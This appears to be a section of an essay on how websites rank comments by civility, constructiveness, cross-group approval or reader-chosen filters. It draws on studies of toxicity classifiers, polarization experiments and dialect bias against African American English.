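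A toxicity classifier might not make that mistake. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that Detoxify gave "Women are not as smart as men" a score of 0.63, even though it contains no rude word. That score was high enough for their extension to hide the sentence, but a site with a threshold of 0.8 would have let it through. The guard comment contains a swear word, a quoted racist insult and open anger, and any of these could raise its score. Classifiers also miss many hateful posts that rely on implied stereotypes, as *Lost in Moderation* found with Perspective. The ranking of the two comments therefore depends on the classifier and the exact wording.

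The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued more broadly, in essays from the 1990s and in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), that rules of debate tend to favour calm, orderly and general speech. People learn to speak this way at universities and in professional jobs, so those who already have influence are usually better at it. They also find it easier to stay calm, because the arrangements under discussion have rarely hurt them. If an audience takes calm as a sign of reasonableness, it discounts the people with the most to complain about before considering what they say. Young wanted public discussion to include greeting, rhetoric and storytelling alongside argument. Lynn Sanders made a similar argument in *Against Deliberation* (1997) and proposed giving more weight to testimony, in which people describe their own experience.

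Deleana Seymour's suspension from Nextdoor under a civility rule is the kind of case Young had in mind, but one case doesn't show how often such suspensions happen. Many people describe racism calmly, and much online rage comes from people who resent hearing about it. The argument is strongest against a site that always ranks calmer comments higher, and weaker against one that demotes only threats and personal abuse.

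### Civility rules can protect the same people

Suppose the guard comment gets ten replies, and three of them call the writer an ape. A ranker that moves those three down protects the person Young worried about. Without that ranking, the writer may well decide never to describe such an incident again.

The rule can also depend on whom or what a comment targets. The New York Times let commenters call liberals in general "snowflakes", but not one another. Similarly, a site could rank insults lower when they are aimed at people in the discussion, without lowering comments that express anger about an event. This would allow some impoliteness but keep the part of civility that protects participants.

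A practical weakness of Papacharissi's standard is that a site has to judge whether a comment's claims deny people their rights, and readers disagree about which claims do. Some would say that a comment opposing affirmative action denies Black Americans' equality, and others that it defends equality. A politeness rule only partly avoids taking sides, since annotators' politics affect what they find offensive. But whatever its readers' politics, a site can defend a ban on personal insults to them more easily than a ruling on affirmative action.

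Whoever makes these judgments also decides whom the rules protect. Chen and Lee simulated moderation teams using ratings of 102,463 comments. With the comment and respondents' age, education and politics held constant, Asian respondents would have removed 39 percent of comments, Black respondents 35 percent and Hispanic respondents 33 percent, all more than white respondents. Women would have removed 33 percent and men 30 percent. Some groups wanted more comments removed without finding them more toxic, so the groups disagreed about what a site should do as well as about what is offensive.

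In the main simulation, one randomly chosen member of a 20-person team moderated each comment. Moderation reduced the toxicity that women perceived by 22.5 percent when men made up 10 percent of the teams, and by 12 percent when they made up 90 percent. For Black users, the reduction reached nearly 30 percent when most moderators were Black. The researchers suggest that people more readily recognise harm that resembles what their own group has experienced.

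The Black respondents wanted more moderation, whereas a simple reading of Young might suggest they would want less. This complicates the argument against civility rules. The simulated teams mostly failed to remove the comments that bothered these respondents. But the collection was built to include many comments that looked toxic, so it is weak evidence of how the same people would rank ordinary discussion or an angry account of racism.

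### Rewarding reasoning, curiosity and stories

A site can raise good comments instead of lowering bad ones. Saltz and colleagues, who worked at Jigsaw, tried this with comments from two New York Times articles, one a political op-ed and the other a list of restaurants. They trained three classifiers to score comments for constructiveness (specific or well-reasoned points), curiosity and personal stories, respectively. They then showed 460 American news readers the first ten comments, either ranked by one of these scores or in the original order.

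The table gives average ratings for the op-ed. Readers rated hostility on a five-point scale and everything else on a four-point scale.

| Readers' rating | Original order | Curiosity first | Constructiveness first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers would get hostile replies | 4.53 | 4.16 | 4.14 |
| Others would treat me with respect | 1.75 | 2.07 | 2.04 |
| Informative | 2.13 | 2.65 | 2.69 |
| Trustworthy | 1.89 | 2.33 | 2.35 |
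| Interesting | 2.21 | 2.59 | 2.63 |

All the differences from the original order were statistically significant except the one for respect under the constructiveness order. The improvements were limited, though, and even with the better orders, readers thought a newcomer would probably get hostile replies. Each order consisted of just ten fixed comments per article, so a few unusually good or bad ones could have affected the results.

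Putting personal stories first made no significant difference for the op-ed, although it made the restaurant comments seem more informative. Some readers felt that stories in a political discussion contained "a lot of emotion" or "bias". Disclosures of racism are personal stories on a political subject, so readers may distrust them even if a site deliberately ranks them higher, as Young would have wanted.

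Ranking by constructiveness still partly rewards civility, because Jigsaw defined a constructive comment as one that makes its points "without disrespect or provocation". The guard comment might be judged both disrespectful and provocative, while the polite argument for unequal voting could pass if it were detailed enough. The top constructive comments were also the longest, and some readers found them tiring. The score may favor people who write at length in a formal style, even when a shorter comment makes a better point.

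In a much larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Each person got either the normal feed or one of five alternatives. One alternative raised posts that scored well on Perspective's experimental "bridging" attributes, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Another used the same scores but subtracted an average of the scores for negative attributes, including insult, identity attack, alienation and moral outrage.

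On average across the five alternatives, polarization fell by 0.03 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees out of 100. Use of X rose by about 20 seconds a day, and use of Facebook and Reddit fell by similar amounts. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, but the alternatives had no effect on well-being or empathy with the other side. The version with penalties reduced polarization significantly by itself, while the version with only rewards did not. Each group had only about 1,300 or 1,400 people, so this is weak evidence that the penalties caused the reduction.

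Young's argument is a direct objection to penalising moral outrage. Someone who describes a racist assault has good reason to be outraged, and the outrage will be obvious to readers. The guard comment might rank higher for telling a personal story, if the site counts that as a bridging quality, but lose that advantage because of its anger. Nobody has reported which effect is larger.

### Approval across divided groups

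A ranker can ignore the text altogether and look at who approves of a comment. X selects crowd-written fact checks partly by whether they win support from people who usually disagree. In the simplest version, which Revel and colleagues describe, a comment's score is its approval rate in whichever group likes it least:

score of comment *i* = min over groups *g* of (share of group *g* that approves of *i*)

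This rule ranks abuse aimed at one group low without requiring anyone to define politeness. A dialect can affect the score only through readers' reactions. But the rule also gives each group a near-veto. Suppose 70 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans approve of an account of racism, while 40 percent of each approve of a remark about the article's photographs. If the parties are equal in size, the account has more supporters overall, but it scores 0.25 and the remark scores 0.40. Since Americans disagree along party lines about how common racism is, accounts of it could often be outranked in this way.

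Revel and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, propose a safeguard called justified representation. It applies when a site with *n* users chooses *k* comments for the top of the page. For every group of at least *n*/*k* users who all approve of the same comment, the site must choose at least one comment that some member of the group approves of. With 1,000 users and ten places, a group needs at least 100 members to qualify.

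This rule need not lower the total score much. Suppose the users fall into *g* groups, each with a comment that all its members like. The site can reserve one of the *k* places for each group and fill the other *k* − *g* with the highest-scoring comments. It then keeps at least (*k* − *g*)/*k* of the best possible total score, so with ten places and two groups it loses at most a fifth. If opinions don't fall into a few such groups, the loss can be much larger.

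The researchers tested the rule on opinions about campus protests from two online sessions of about 300 people each. For each of ten questions, they chose eight comments and estimated how many participants would approve of none of them.

| Ranking method | Approve of none, without the rule | Approve of none, with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | 18% | 5% |
| Approval across left, centre and right | 15% | 4% |
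| Perspective's bridging scores | 4% | 2% |

Ranking comments by approval across political groups left out almost as many people as ranking them by popularity. Ranking by Perspective's bridging scores left out the fewest, even though those scores were based only on the comments' text. The researchers caution that software estimated most of the votes and may have favoured long comments, which also tend to get higher bridging scores.

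The safeguard suits sites that worry about privacy because it identifies groups from their votes, without needing to know anyone's race or dialect. But its protection is weak, especially for small groups. If Black readers make up 6 percent of a site's users and the site highlights ten comments, they are too few to qualify unless other users vote with them. Even if they do qualify, the rule requires only that one member of the group approve of a highlighted comment. The rule protects people as voters rather than as writers of comments, and a disclosure that starts near the bottom of the page may never get the votes it needs.

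### Letting readers choose

Letting readers set their own filters avoids imposing one idea of civility on everyone. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people rerank their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. The team behind the X experiment has published its code, so other people can build similar rankers without a platform's help.

An optional filter protects people who get racist abuse, and it limits the damage when the classifier is wrong. If a fifth of readers turn on a filter that mistakes a comment in AAE for abuse, the writer loses only that fifth of the audience. But readers who find talk of racism unpleasant may be the first to filter it out, and the writer may have hoped to reach them.

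The default setting matters a lot because many people never change it. A toxicity filter that is on by default works much like the site's own ranking, even if users can turn it off.

### Untested for dialect

None of the ranking experiments described here reports how it scored comments in AAE. Jigsaw's documentation gives the overall accuracy of each of the three classifiers, as an AUC between 0.86 and 0.96, but doesn't break it down by dialect. Three to ten crowdworkers labelled each training comment. Jigsaw trained the toxicity model in a similar way, so similar problems could arise. For example, a worker who thinks AAE sounds careless may be less likely to label a comment in AAE as well reasoned.

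In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, models given each text's dialect more often scored SAE higher on positive traits and AAE higher on negative ones. The two kinds of score were closely linked, so a ranker that rewards good qualities could have the same bias as one that penalises bad ones. A model that ranks comments by comparing them with each other might also be more biased than one that scores them separately.

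*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) hints at a way to limit this. Language models associated AAE with negative adjectives much more strongly when they assessed the writer as a neighbour or roommate than as a tenant. The study suggests that the formal criteria for choosing tenants limited the bias. If that carries over to comments, a model asked whether a comment gives a specific reason may be fairer than one asked whether it is thoughtful. Both studies looked at judgments of people, though, so this would need to be tested on comments.

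The check would take little work, because a site could reuse the matched AAE and SAE texts from its toxicity audit and score them for constructiveness, curiosity or anything else it plans to reward. It should do this even if it has already tested its toxicity scores, because bias in the new scores can add to bias in the toxicity scores. In the invented discussion where the site ranked comments by quality minus toxicity, AAE comments got about 10 percent of the top ten places instead of 20 percent, and that assumed the quality score was fair. If the quality score were also 0.1 too low for AAE comments, their share would fall to about 4 percent.
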